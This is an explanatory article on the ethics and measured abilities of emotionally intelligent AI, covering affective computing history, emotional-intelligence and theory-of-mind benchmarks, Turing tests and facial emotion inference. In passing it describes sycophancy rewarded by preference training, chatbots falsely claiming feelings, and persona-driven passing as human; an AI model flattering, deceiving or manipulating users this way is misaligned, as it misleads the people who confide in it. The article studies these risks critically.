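# The ethics of socially and emotionally intelligent AI: research and deployment

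## What socially and emotionally intelligent AI is

Socially and emotionally intelligent AI is a loose name for computer systems that infer what people feel, think and want, and adjust their behaviour in response. It covers chatbots that console people, software that rates a caller's mood from the sound of their voice, robots that keep older people company, and apps that offer a friend or a romantic partner. Engineers have worked on parts of the problem since the 1960s. Most of the recent progress has come from large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous collections of human writing. Many people now talk to them about their private lives. The ethical worries are about privacy, deception, manipulation and dependence, and they arise from different parts of what these systems do.

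### The main terms, in one conversation

Suppose a woman named Maya tells a chatbot late one evening that her presentation went fine, and that her manager said "interesting" and moved on to the next item. She ends the message with "whatever." The chatbot replies that this sounds like a letdown after two weeks of preparation, that "interesting" from a busy manager can mean several things, and that she could ask him about it tomorrow instead of writing to him tonight. It also says, "My heart sank a little when I read that."

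Psychologists use *affect* to mean emotions, moods and feelings. Maya's affect is disappointment, perhaps with some underlying anger, and she has named neither. *Affective computing* means building systems that recognise, interpret, simulate or respond to human emotion.

*Emotional intelligence*, in the model that the psychologists John Mayer and Peter Salovey developed in the 1990s, has four branches:

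- Perceiving emotions: noticing that "whatever" carries disappointment.
- Using emotions to think: knowing, say, that a low mood helps with finding flaws in a plan and hurts when writing to one's boss.
- Understanding emotions: seeing that disappointment needs an earlier hope, and that it can harden into resentment.
- Managing emotions, one's own or another person's: helping Maya settle before she acts.

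The branch about using emotions applies poorly to machines. As far as anyone can show, a chatbot has no moods to help it think and can only apply what people have written about how moods affect thinking.

*Social intelligence* is the ability to infer what others think, want and expect, and to act suitably in response. *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents* (Mathur, Liang and colleagues, 2026) lists the competencies that frameworks commonly include: social perception, social knowledge and memory, social reasoning, theory of mind, and social interaction. The reply to Maya shows some of this intelligence by leaving out tips on her slides, which she had not asked for.

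*Theory of mind* means attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others in order to predict what they will do. Here it requires distinguishing what the manager thought of the presentation from what Maya believes he thought. He may have been impressed but late for another meeting. Maya will act on her belief whether or not it is true, so predicting whether she sends an angry email requires tracking that belief.

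Bakir and McStay (2024), in *Is Deception in Emulated Empathy Innately Bad?*, divide empathy into two kinds. Weak empathy is sensing, reading, profiling or judging people's states and interacting with them on that basis. It can serve any purpose, including fraud. Strong empathy includes those skills and adds fellow-feeling, solidarity, co-presence and responsibility toward the other person. *Emulated empathy* is a machine's display of the outward signs of strong empathy, and the term does not imply that the machine feels anything. Shevlin, in *All too human?*, thinks it highly unlikely that existing systems have conscious mental states, but warns that the science behind that judgement is unsettled.

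### Inferring, responding, expressing

The reply to Maya draws on three abilities: inferring her state, choosing what to do about it, and expressing an apparent feeling. A system can easily have some of these without the others. Call-centre software that flags an angry customer to a supervisor only infers a state. A recorded apology for a long wait expresses an apparent feeling without inferring anyone's state. A tutoring program that offers a frustrated pupil an easier problem infers a state and responds to it, but need not express any feeling.

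The ethical objections divide the same way. Maya might object to the inference because she never chose to reveal her disappointment. She might object to the choice of response if it served the company's interests and not hers. And she might object to the last sentence because it falsely claims that the system's heart sank. Deleting that sentence would remove the most obvious deception but would not address the other two objections.

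Users also misjudge which abilities a system has, as researchers have long observed. Mathur and colleagues point out that people may credit an agent with social intelligence when its skills are limited or brittle, and may overlook skills it does have.

### From ELIZA to companion apps

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, developed the program ELIZA between 1964 and 1966. Its best-known script imitated a psychotherapist. The program searched a typed sentence for keywords, swapped the pronouns and returned part of the sentence as a question or a prompt to go on. It had no representation of the person's feelings. Many students still found it easy to talk to and, as Shevlin recounts, shared quite personal information with it. Weizenbaum's secretary, who knew what the program was, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Some psychiatrists proposed similar automated therapy.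 Weizenbaum was appalled, and in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he argued that people should not give certain tasks to computers, even if computers could do them.

Rosalind Picard, an engineer at MIT, gave research on emotion in computing the name "affective computing" in a 1995 technical report and a 1997 book. She based her argument partly on neurology. Patients whose brain injuries blunt their emotions often make terrible everyday decisions, which suggests that emotion helps people reason well. Picard concluded that computers would need some emotional abilities to deal intelligently with people.

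Many of the systems that followed were classifiers, programs that sort inputs into categories. A developer first settles how to describe emotion. Fu (2025), in *Foundation of Affective Computing & Interaction*, covers two standard options: the six basic emotions of the psychologist Paul Ekman (anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise), or a pair of scales, one from unpleasant to pleasant and the other from calm to excited. People then label a large set of photographs or recordings. Software reduces each face to measurements, such as how far the corners of the lips rise, and each voice to features such as pitch and loudness. A statistical model learns which measurements go with which labels, and for a new face it outputs a score for each category. (Newer classifiers learn the useful measurements directly from the image or sound.)

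Companies turned this into products. Affectiva, which Picard founded with Rana el Kaliouby in 2009, measured people's facial expressions as they watched advertisements, and other firms sold voice analysis to call centres. A classifier of this kind can only output labels from its list, and it usually has no information about the situation. Given Maya's face, it might return "neutral" with a high score, without taking into account the manager or the two weeks of preparation.

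Chatbots meanwhile improved slowly until language models arrived. Shevlin traces the change to the transformer, a neural network design from 2017, and to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, after which many friendship and romance apps appeared. Replika, an older app marketed as a companion "who cares", had more than 10 million registered users when Shevlin wrote. Some companion apps let users design the personality, some offer a fixed character, and some imitate a real person, living or dead.

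### How a language model acquires social behaviour

A language model does not need a list of emotions to behave socially. Training adds some layers of its social behaviour, and the product around the model adds others.

The bottom layer is human text. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next word in a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to improve the prediction. Novels, forums and advice columns are full of people reacting to one another. To predict what follows "She said she was fine and shut the door", it helps to have learned that she is probably not fine, and the model can learn this without anyone labeling the sentence "sad". Bakir and McStay attribute empathic replies to training text that includes conversations in which people display empathy. Testing is needed to determine how much real understanding of minds this produces. A model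 at this stage can continue a cruel exchange as fluently as a kind one.

Developers then train the model on examples of good conversation, and after that comes *preference training*. Raters, either people or other models standing in for them, compare two replies to the same message. In a common version, a second model learns to give each reply a score *r* that fits the raters' choices, on the assumption that

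probability of preferring A to B = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Raters are equally likely to pick either reply when the scores are equal, and they pick A about 88% of the time when it leads by two points. The developers then adjust the language model to produce replies with high scores. A reply that acknowledges Maya's disappointment will probably beat one that opens with slide advice, and after many thousands of comparisons the model becomes tactful by default. But the rater judges a reply on the spot, and nobody checks how Maya is doing a month later, so the same process can reward flattery, or *sycophancy*.

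A company can also give the model a set character, with a name, a history and a manner of speaking, either through instructions that the model receives before every conversation or through training. Users do some of this themselves. In the US survey reported in the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 28% of people who use chatbots for social and personal purposes had given the bot instructions for how to treat them, and 19% had given it a name.

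A language model on its own carries nothing over from one conversation to the next. To make the character last, the product stores earlier conversations, or notes on them, and adds the relevant pieces to the text the model receives. This is how a chatbot could bring up Maya's two weeks of preparation. Shevlin judged ChatGPT poorly suited to a lasting relationship because it could retain so little over a long dialogue. Memory features have since removed much of that obstacle.

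Voice gives these systems another way to read and express emotion. Older voice assistants turned speech into text and lost the tone. OpenAI's GPT-4o, announced in May 2024, could respond to sound and video and speak with emotional inflection. Bakir and McStay describe systems that analyze both how people speak and what they say, using the words to improve what is inferred from the tone. Such systems combine the older voice classifier with the language model, and the privacy questions about the classifier also apply to the language model.

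### What people use it for, and how many do

Companionship gets the most attention, but this kind of AI has other established uses. Paro, a robot seal, comforts people with dementia. In education, tutoring software and small robots respond to a child's frustration or boredom. Customer service departments use emotional cues to route calls and coach staff. Monitoring systems check drivers for drowsiness or patients for distress. Fu also lists military and security applications.

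Much social use of AI happens on products not designed for it. Shevlin calls this "indirect" social AI and gives the examples of AI therapists, life coaches and personal tutors, which people may come to rely on for company. The Imagining the Digital Future Center found that 83% of companion users in its sample had used ChatGPT in the past six months, compared with 8% for Character.AI, a service built around characters. These figures include use for any purpose, so they do not show where the intimate conversations took place, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that most took place on general assistants.

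Estimates of how many people turn to AI for emotional support run from a few per cent to a third, largely because the surveys count different people and different uses. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) gives shares of all US adults, including those who don't use chatbots. Oxford Internet Institute's *UK adults increasingly seek emotional support and companionship from AI* (2026) gives a share of regular users only. *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) describes a study of adults who already use generative AI. The Imagining the Digital Future Center counted anyone who had used a language model for at least one of seven purposes, including amusement. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, counted social interaction along with support and companionship, according to eWeek's *33%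 of UK Citizens Now Use AI for Therapy* (2025).

| Source | Date | Share | Of whom | Use counted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 10% | US adults | Emotional support or advice |
| Pew Research Center | February 2026 | 4% | US adults | Companionship |
| Imagining the Digital Future Center | May 2026 | 27% | US adult internet users | Any of seven personal uses, including amusement |
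| Oxford Internet Institute | December 2025 | 31% | Regular UK users of language models | Personal and emotional support, including help with decisions |
| eWeek, on the AI Security Institute | December 2025 | About 33% | UK citizens | Emotional support, companionship or social interaction |
| Gawel | November 2026 (published) | Nearly a third | Adults who use generative AI | Emotional support, coping advice or other mental health help |

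The two American surveys agree more closely than they seem to. Of the 27%, 38% had asked for advice on personal matters and 20% had turned to AI when lonely, or roughly 10% and 5% of adult internet users. These figures are close to Pew's 10% and 4%. Together they suggest that about one adult in ten in the United States uses chatbots for emotional support and about one in twenty-five for company. The British numbers are higher, but the wording is broader. Frequent use is rarer, at nearly 10% weekly and 4% daily in the AI Security Institute's figures.

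The share of people who get emotional support from AI varies between groups. Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026) puts it at 20% for ages 18 to 29 and 2% for those 65 and over. In the study that Gawel describes, almost half of the generative AI users with severe psychological distress turned to these tools for help. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, announced in *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) that both children and adults were turning to chatbots for companionship. Telecompaper's *Young people leading use of AI chatbots in UK* reports that 9% of users aged 8 to 17 had used one for company or for someone to talk to.

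### Why research and deployment raise different questions

Showing in a laboratory that a system detects frustration accurately does not settle whether a school should install it. Mathur and colleagues give the example of a robot that drives up to help hospital visitors, who may welcome it, and a home robot that asks a question in the middle of a family argument. They surveyed 200 US adults, who were told to assume that the agent would perform at least as well as an average human but were still far more willing to see such agents exist for other people than to seek them out for themselves. The sample is small, and some people may simply have had no need for the service, as the researchers note. But doubts about competence should not explain the gap, because participants were told to assume the agent was competent.

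Research participants are also in a different position from people who use deployed systems. An institutional review board, a committee that vets research on people, approved that survey. Participants earned $12 an hour, and half of them finished within 17.5 minutes. Someone who confides in a companion app may do so for years, and the company can change the companion's personality without approval from any comparable committee. For researchers, the main questions are what they owe participants and whether others could misuse what they publish. For companies that deploy these systems, the questions are who uses them, in what state of mind, for how long, and who profits. Companies do not fully control the answers, since an AI homework tutor can become a teenager's confidant without anyone deciding that it should.

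## How well AI reads, reasons about and responds to emotions

Language models outscore the average person on standard written tests of emotional intelligence. They do much worse at noticing hidden feelings, predicting which reply a particular person would prefer, or staying firm with an angry user without making things worse. Most published tests used models from 2024 and 2025, and even recent tests mostly cover nothing newer than models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Developers have since released stronger models, so the pattern of strengths and weaknesses matters more than the exact scores.

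### Scores on written tests

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave six models five tests that psychologists use on people. Two were versions of ChatGPT (4 and o1), and the others were DeepSeek V3, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Copilot 365 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. The team's own account of the work, *Can Large Language Models reason about emotions like humans?*, includes a sample item. Alex is walking home from work and suddenly feels fear. The likeliest cause is either forgotten office keys, the sound of laughter, a barking dog behind a fence, or footsteps in a dark alley. (The footsteps are the correct answer.)

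The models averaged 81% and people averaged 56%. The human figure comes from the studies that first validated the tests, so this was not a side-by-side comparison.

The researchers also had ChatGPT-4 write a new version of each test and gave old and new versions to 467 people. The versions were equally difficult. The researchers could not show that they were equivalent in clarity, realism and several other qualities, but the differences were small. People's scores on the two versions correlated at 0.46. Writing items that work this well requires a good deal of usable knowledge about which situations produce which feelings.

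### From a score to an ability

It is tempting to go straight from 81% to the conclusion that these models can help people with their emotions. That conclusion needs five premises:

1. The model scores well on a test of emotional intelligence.
2. It does so by reasoning about emotions, and not by recalling the items or following familiar patterns in them.
3. The answers that the test counts as correct are correct for the people who will use the model.
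4. A model that picks good answers on paper also gives good replies in conversation.
5. Replies that look good to a rater help the person who receives them.

For people, there is some evidence that scores on written tests of emotional intelligence predict skill in conversation. Schlegel and colleagues note that people with high emotional intelligence tend to form stronger relationships and communicate more effectively. But this is a correlation among people, who learn to name and handle feelings in the same years and the same relationships. A language model learns both skills from text and later training, and there is no reason to assume that it develops them together.

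The Schlegel team also argues that a model could perform at its best every time, whereas people often do worse in daily life than they could because they are tired or because reading someone accurately would be uncomfortable. Results on whether models are this consistent are mixed.

### Recalled answers and altered stories

One of the five tests dates from 2008, so its items may be in the training data of a model trained on much of the web. ChatGPT-4 also wrote new items, which suggests that it wasn't relying on recall alone, but writing in the style of a familiar test is easier than answering an unfamiliar one. A better check is to change the items and see whether the model's answers change as they should.

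Researchers have done this mostly with tests of theory of mind. In the classic Sally-Anne test, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves it to a box. Predicting that Sally will look in the basket requires separating what she believes from what is true. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026), which proposes a new kind of test, cites earlier work in which models failed after trivial changes to such tasks. For example, the box might be transparent, so that Sally can see the marble when she comes back. A model that still answers "basket" is repeating the answer to the original story.

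Models' performance on unaltered tasks depends heavily on the task. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) lists a study in which GPT-4 matched or beat adults on the Strange Stories test, where characters say things they do not literally mean. On ToMBench, a broader set of tasks, GPT-4 scored about 10 points below humans, who scored 85.4%. The survey warns that structured tasks may overstate how robust models' social reasoning is.

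Newer models are also uneven, which a single score for "theory of mind" would hide. In *OmniToM* (2026), GPT-5 scored 89 on false-belief stories like Sally's and 73 on stories about faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without realising it. Qwen3 32B, a smaller model, scored 51 on the false-belief stories and 76 on the faux pas stories.

*Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (September 2026) tests how well models read emotions. It draws on appraisal theory, which holds that emotions come from how a person evaluates an event. For each sentence, the model picks the emotion of each of two people from five options. GPT-5.5 scored highest of seven models, with 67.3 out of 100 on a measure that gives rare and common emotions equal weight. Two human annotators scored 93.0, but their score is inflated because the answer key was made by settling disagreements between their own labels. Llama 3.3 70B,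 a model from 2024, scored 66.3, so two years of rapid general progress added about one point, at least on this test.

### Whose answers count as correct

The tests in the Schlegel study came from Australia and Switzerland, and the models were trained mainly on Western text. A model can therefore score well partly because its training text reflects the test-writers' assumptions. The team acknowledges that behaviour that counts as emotionally intelligent in one culture may be inappropriate in another.

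*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test called FACET, which has 480 items, each in Chinese and English. GPT drafted many of them, and a panel of psychologists and psychotherapists rewrote and filtered the drafts. An answer key covers 300 of the items. On the items about recognising emotions, a model has to choose from a list of 62 emotions and match the experts exactly. Blind guessing would get under 2% of the single-answer items right, so scores in the fifties are well above chance.

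Hidden emotions were the hardest for all nine models to recognise. In one item, Mary has found out that her husband secretly deletes his chats with an ex-girlfriend. He denies it, and she remarks that the two of them are chatting so happily that perhaps she should leave them to it. Taken literally, she is offering to withdraw, but the correct answer is dissatisfaction or anger. In English, no model got more than 38.33% of such items right, while the best score for openly stated emotions was 60.28%.

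The models tended to mistake restrained resistance for hurt. In one workplace scene, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature and gives no specifics. The junior asks, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labelled this as grievance, while the experts had labelled it dissatisfaction. Lv and colleagues suggest that people often spell out hurt feelings in writing, while resistance shows in rank and politeness, which are mostly lost in a short transcript. Maya's "whatever" would be hard to label for the same reason.

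GPT-5 recognised 57.60% of hidden emotions in Chinese and 31.94% in English on the same scenes. The researchers used back-translation to check that the items kept their meaning, and they attribute the gap to culture. But they chose the 62 emotions partly for their relevance to Chinese emotional expression, so the English labels may fit less well.

Some answer keys are open to dispute in any language. In one FACET item, a best man has seen the groom behave promiscuously at the bachelor party, and the bride asks him whether he noticed anything unusual. The correct answer, according to the key, is to advise her to postpone the wedding if her doubts persist. Many sensible people would tell her to talk to the groom, which is scored as wrong. A model that gets the item wrong may understand the situation as well as the experts do but have different values.

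### From recognising a feeling to replying well

FACET's remaining items required each model to write replies to emotional messages. A judge model compared the replies in pairs, and Lv and colleagues turned the wins and losses into Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players. The English results for five of the nine models show how little recognition and conversation had to do with each other:

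| Model | Accuracy on answer-key items | Accuracy on hidden emotions | Dialogue rating | Dialogue rank of nine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 57.4% | 38.3% | 1041 | 7 |
| GPT-5 | 53.8% | 31.9% | 949 | 8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 53.4% | 33.3% | 1079 | 6 |
| Kimi-K2 | 46.9% | 23.3% | 1263 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 44.0% | 25.8% | 1164 | 2 |

In Chinese, GPT-5 came second on the items with an answer key but last in dialogue, where it tended to move quickly to advice, a habit the researchers call "solution-output mode". For example, one user had prepared a candlelit anniversary dinner, but her husband came home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao, a Chinese model, pointed out that contrast. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication frameworks and a list of options. In English, GPT-5 ranked near the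 top for helping users cope but at the bottom for matching their tone and sounding natural, as its advice was good but came too early and sounded impersonal.

Gemini 2.5 Pro was both the judge and one of the models tested. Favouritism probably explains little, since its scores put it only seventh in English. The scoring rules are a bigger concern. Lv and colleagues chose this judge partly because it marked down replies that were correct but formulaic, and they also penalised long replies. This put models that write long, structured answers at a disadvantage, and a user who wanted options might have preferred GPT-5.

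*AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) compares models' predictions with users' own reports of their emotions and preferences. Eleven American adults held 200 text conversations with models whose names they did not know, on assigned topics such as money or friends. At each turn they could tag their own emotions, and they recorded what the model had done and what they would have preferred it to do. They also ranked three replies: the model's original, a second attempt that took their preferences into account, and one they wrote themselves. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then predicted all of these responses turn by turn from the transcripts.

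Opus 4.7 was best at predicting which of two replies the participant preferred, with 64.6% accuracy compared with 50% for guessing. Five of the 11 models ranked replies in an order that was slightly negatively correlated with the participants' rankings. Opus 4.7 scored lowest on yes-or-no questions about how the participant wanted the model to behave, at 76.7%, while Mistral Large scored highest, at 82.7%. The models differed little in how well they named emotions.

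Performance probably differed across these skills because they draw on different knowledge. General knowledge of situations is often enough to name an emotion, and general norms of conversation often determine such things as whether a reply should be gentle. Choosing between two decent replies depends on the individual, such as whether Maya wants company in her disappointment or a plan for the morning. Most of the models did not improve when given a participant's psychological profile. People also find it hard to predict which reply someone will prefer. In a small pilot, three human annotators did this for seven of the conversations, with accuracy ranging from 50% to 72%.

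The sample limits what AttuneBench can establish. Its 200 conversations come from 11 native English speakers in one country, some of whom contributed far more than others. The researchers calculated the error margins as if the conversations were independent, which understates the uncertainty about how the models would do with new people. They did check that the main rankings held for most participants, and the two Opus models led on preferences for seven of the 11. All the models were worse at tracking the emotions of participants with mental health or neurodevelopmental diagnoses, with an average score of 0.202 against 0.310 for the others. Only five people had a diagnosis, and the standard mood checklist may not suit them, so this result justifies a larger study but is too weak to show how big the problem is.

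*When Empathy Misses the Goal* (Ariel and Laban, 2026) scored replies from 18 models to 230 scenarios and found that many models jump to solutions, as GPT-5 does, but also make the opposite mistake. In the worst case, 41.9% of replies to people who had asked for emotional support offered unrequested problem-solving. In other scenarios, models were warm but failed to mention practical limits that the user needed to know. Lv and colleagues suspect that preference training encourages formulaic empathy, but they did not test this directly. Ariel and Laban compared versions of one open model, OLMo-2, at different stages of training. It failed to combine empathy with practical limits in 52.3% of cases after training on example conversations, and in 13.8% after a form of preference training. The effect of preference training therefore seems to depend on what the raters reward.

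A single reply also says little about how a difficult conversation ends. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *EIBench*, had 15 models talk for several turns with a simulated user, a second model that played a role and updated two numbers after each reply: how upset the user was, and how willing to engage. When the user's state improves, the score on each number is

progress = (final value − starting value) / (target value − starting value).

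If the user's anger starts at 75 and a realistic good outcome is 30, a conversation that ends at 60 scores one third. If the anger ends above 75, the score is negative.

Claude Sonnet 4.6, the overall leader, scored +56.5 out of 100 at comforting a distressed user and +43.8 at building rapport. It scored −14.6 in scenes where the user pressed it to give up a boundary it needed to keep. All 15 models scored below zero in these scenes, meaning they left the user worse off than at the start. Some refused rigidly, and others sent long, polite templates that did not address the complaint. The users were simulated, but people also made more than 4,000 comparisons of the same models. Their ranking agreed well with the main simulator's (a correlation of 0.82).

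Training on the simulator's feedback raised the overall score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from −22.4 to +22.4, but its score for holding a boundary reached only +0.2. In *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents on tasks for emotional simulated users, another small model scored 38.1% after special tuning, slightly above the much larger MiniMax-M3. Much of this skill evidently depends on what developers train for.

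Developers have clearly chosen to train their models for emergencies. *K-Bench* (2026) tested 33 models in 200 simulated conversations about suicide, self-harm, domestic violence and drug misuse, along with some that involved no risk. The leading models combined good support with scores above 95 for handling risk, while weaker models varied widely in how well they asked about it. Models have more trouble judging how serious a case is. GPT-5 chose the correct level of suicide risk, from five options, in 64% of FACET's written cases in English, and most models tended to overestimate the danger.

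### Passing as a person

In the Turing test, which Alan Turing proposed in 1950, a judge chats by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with five-minute conversations, and judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The prompt told the model to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and slang, according to Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*. Without that persona, the figure fell to 36%. In a later run with 15-minute conversations, judges took GPT-5, again with a persona, for the human 59% of the time.

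Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, predicted that a model would fail to pass as human in Finnish, which has less training text and a wide gap between formal and everyday speech. They had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own persona prompt. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 of 36 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. Judges did worst when they relied on casual language as a sign of a human, and somewhat better than chance when they looked for memories, tastes and feelings. The study was too small to rule out a modest ability to spot the machine.

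AI does not always pass for human. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a game in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats and recognised a bot 60% of the time. Passing is harder still in speech. In *Human or Machine?* (2026), listeners judged real English speakers to be human 86.7% of the time, but judged no artificial voice to be human more than 38% of the time. Segersven and Henttonen recount a test among rock climbers in which a model could use the slang but could not talk convincingly about fear while climbing.

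A model needs some social skill to pass the Turing test, because it has to match what a judge expects of a stranger. It needs little ability to read emotions, because a judge making small talk for five minutes shows few feelings. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen argues that the test increasingly measures humanlikeness.

### Empathy as onlookers rate it

Chatbots also do well when people rate their empathy directly. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, reviewed 15 studies that compared the two on questions from real patients. In 13 of them, raters found at least one chatbot significantly more empathic. The average gap was 0.87 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, the chance that a random chatbot reply beats a random professional's is

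Φ(0.87 / √2) ≈ 0.73,

where Φ gives the share of a normal distribution below a value. So the chatbot would win about 73% of pairings.

The raters all read text, and none had asked the questions themselves. They included clinicians, students and people standing in for the patients. Fourteen of the 15 studies used unvalidated measures, often a single question with a five-point scale. The one study that used a validated scale found a gap of only 0.15, while a study of questions from social media found 1.91. Only two studies had professionals answer their own patients with the records in front of them. The chatbot scored 0.48 higher in one, and the dermatologists scored 0.99 higher in the other.

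Length probably accounts for part of the chatbots' lead. In one study, full-length chatbot replies scored significantly higher than those of plastic surgeons and their colleagues, but brief ones did not. Surgeons have little time between appointments to write replies as long as a chatbot's. Some of the chatbots may also have seen the questions before, since six studies drew on public forums, but Howcroft and colleagues think this made little difference. Nearly all the studies used GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

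These ratings seem to conflict with *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey which reports that models do well at cognitive empathy (working out what someone feels) but fall below people on affective empathy (sharing the feeling). However, the survey draws partly on standardised psychological instruments, while Howcroft's raters mostly gave a general impression of a medical reply. In both cases, a model's "affective" score can only reflect its text, so it measures emulated empathy. The premise that well-rated replies help patients has the least evidence behind it and remains uncertain.

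### Which abilities matter for which ethical worry

Emotional privacy depends on what AI can infer about people's feelings, and its low scores on hidden emotions offer less protection than they might seem to. A company that wants to know which users are unhappy only needs to roughly separate good moods from bad, not choose the right one of 62 labels. Faces and voices add further signals. Errors also do harm, for instance when software records an employee's resistance as hurt, or misreads people with a diagnosis more often than others.

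A system can deceive users by expressing more understanding than it has. Kimi-K2 ranked first in FACET's English dialogues but sixth at answering questions about emotion. Someone talking to it would naturally take its warmth as a sign of understanding. If developers improve expression faster than recognition, users will make that mistake more often.

The abilities relevant to manipulation are theory of mind and predicting what will move a particular person. The best model scored 64.6% on preferences, which suggests that tailoring a message to one individual is still unreliable. But someone who can test messages on thousands of users does not need to read each user well, and persuasion experiments measure that kind of influence more directly.

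Dependence is more closely related to comfort and rapport, the models' strongest skills in EIBench, and to setting limits, their weakest. These results suggest that a companion app that tells a lonely user to log off will probably leave that user more upset. A company that watches its ratings then has a reason to stop setting the limit, although it would be better to train the model to set it kindly.

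## Inferring emotions from faces, voices and behaviour

Software can also infer emotions from a face, a voice, a heartbeat or the way someone types. Cameras and microphones record facial movements and vocal sounds fairly well, but the evidence that these reveal what a person feels is much weaker. Predicting what the person will do next is even less certain. Even accurate software would raise a privacy problem, especially at work and in school, where people can rarely refuse. The European Union has banned most emotion inference in both places, and California has passed a ban for workplaces.

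### Expressions, feelings and conduct

Suppose Maya's employer runs analysis software on its video calls. After her presentation, the software could report that she frowned for three seconds, that she was angry, or that she is likely to resign. The frown is an expression, which anyone can check against the recording. The anger is a feeling, which only Maya can report, and she may be unwilling to say or unsure what she felt. Resigning is future behaviour, so the employer can check that prediction by waiting to see whether she leaves.

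A system's accuracy at detecting facial expressions is poor evidence that it can infer emotions, and its accuracy at inferring emotions is poor evidence that it can predict what people will do. A person may frown because the sun is in their eyes, and most angry employees do not resign. Inferring emotions from voices and behaviour raises the same problem. A microphone can measure loudness, but people raise their voices because they are angry, excited or on a bad connection.

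Psychologists have often blurred the first two tasks. In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) distinguish whether observers can tell what someone feels from how they react to a face, regardless of what the person feels. Most "emotion recognition" studies answer only the second question, because they use posed faces. Two-thirds of face perception studies in psychology and neuroscience between 2000 and 2020 used photographs from four sources. For some of these, the photographer told people which muscles to move without naming an emotion. To show disgust, they wrinkled their noses, parted their lips and pulled the lower lip down, but they didn't have to feel disgusted.

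Computer scientists have also used these photographs. A classifier that scores 95% on them has matched the intended labels 95% of the time, but the score doesn't measure how accurately it identifies what people feel. Testing that requires spontaneous expressions and some record of what each person felt. Such records are imperfect, as Dawel and colleagues acknowledge. People misreport their feelings, and a film clip chosen to make viewers sad doesn't sadden everyone.

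### The dispute over what faces reveal

Basic-emotion theory, which Paul Ekman did most to develop, holds that humans evolved a small set of emotions, each with a characteristic facial signal. Its best-known evidence comes from Papua New Guinea. *Cultural differences in the production of emotional facial expressions* (2026) recounts how Ekman asked members of a preliterate group to show how they would look if, say, their child had died. Americans recognised the expressions with high accuracy, and the group reliably recognised expressions that Americans had posed.

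According to Lisa Feldman Barrett's *theory of constructed emotion*, the brain constructs an emotion from bodily sensations, past experience and the situation. Emotions therefore have no fixed signals, and one person's anger can look quite different on different days. Observers make a best guess from everything they know, including the person's face.

The classic review of the evidence is by Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019), in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*. They found that people do scowl when angry and smile when happy more often than chance would predict. But they identified three problems for anyone who wants to work backwards from the face:

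- Reliability: people often feel an emotion without making the expected face.
- Specificity: the same face can accompany several emotions, or none. People also scowl when they concentrate.
- Generalisability: researchers had not adequately studied how the links vary with culture and context.

Neuroscience News' *Emotion-detection applications built on outdated science* reprints a press release in which the researchers concluded that software might detect facial movements but does not detect their psychological meaning.

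Later meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, measured how closely emotions are linked to their predicted facial expressions. Durán and Fernández-Dols (2021) found an average effect of 0.13 for emotions appearing together with the complete predicted expression. A broader analysis of 76 studies and 4,487 participants, reported in *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions, when portraying emotional states*, found an average correlation of 0.31 between an emotion and its predicted expression. The expression appeared in about 22% of the episodes in which people felt the emotion.

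Defenders of basic-emotion theory interpret the same data differently. In *Emotions do reliably co-occur with predicted facial signals* (2023), a reply to Durán and Fernández-Dols, Witkower and colleagues point out that the association is up to 1.5 times as large as the average effect in social psychology.

Both sides can be right because they are answering different questions. A correlation of 0.31 is reasonable evidence that emotions and expressions are connected. But it also means that expressions account for only about 10% of the variation in emotions (0.31² ≈ 0.10), which is far too little to infer what an individual is feeling. Software that detected the predicted expressions perfectly, but used no other information, would miss the emotion in about 78% of episodes. Many of these episodes took place in laboratories, and stronger feelings may show more clearly.

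Basic-emotion theorists attribute mismatches between emotion and expression to social rules about what to show, deliberate self-control, differences in facial muscles and measurement error. These explanations may defend the theory, but they do not help software infer what someone feels. If Maya smiles at her manager to hide her anger, the camera records a smile whichever theory is correct.

The theories have also moved closer together. Keltner, Cordaro and colleagues, in *Keltner and Cordaro vs. Fridlund vs. Russell*, defend basic emotions but accept that some have no distinct facial expression, and they also consider voice, gaze, posture and touch. *A multi-level framework for the functions of emotions and their expressions* (2026) argues that an emotion can evolve without a universal facial expression, since showing it sometimes does more harm than good. Jealousy, envy and regret seem to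 be examples. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (2025) argues that the camps mostly study different things, with basic-emotion theorists asking how emotions evolved and constructionists asking what causes a feeling in the moment.

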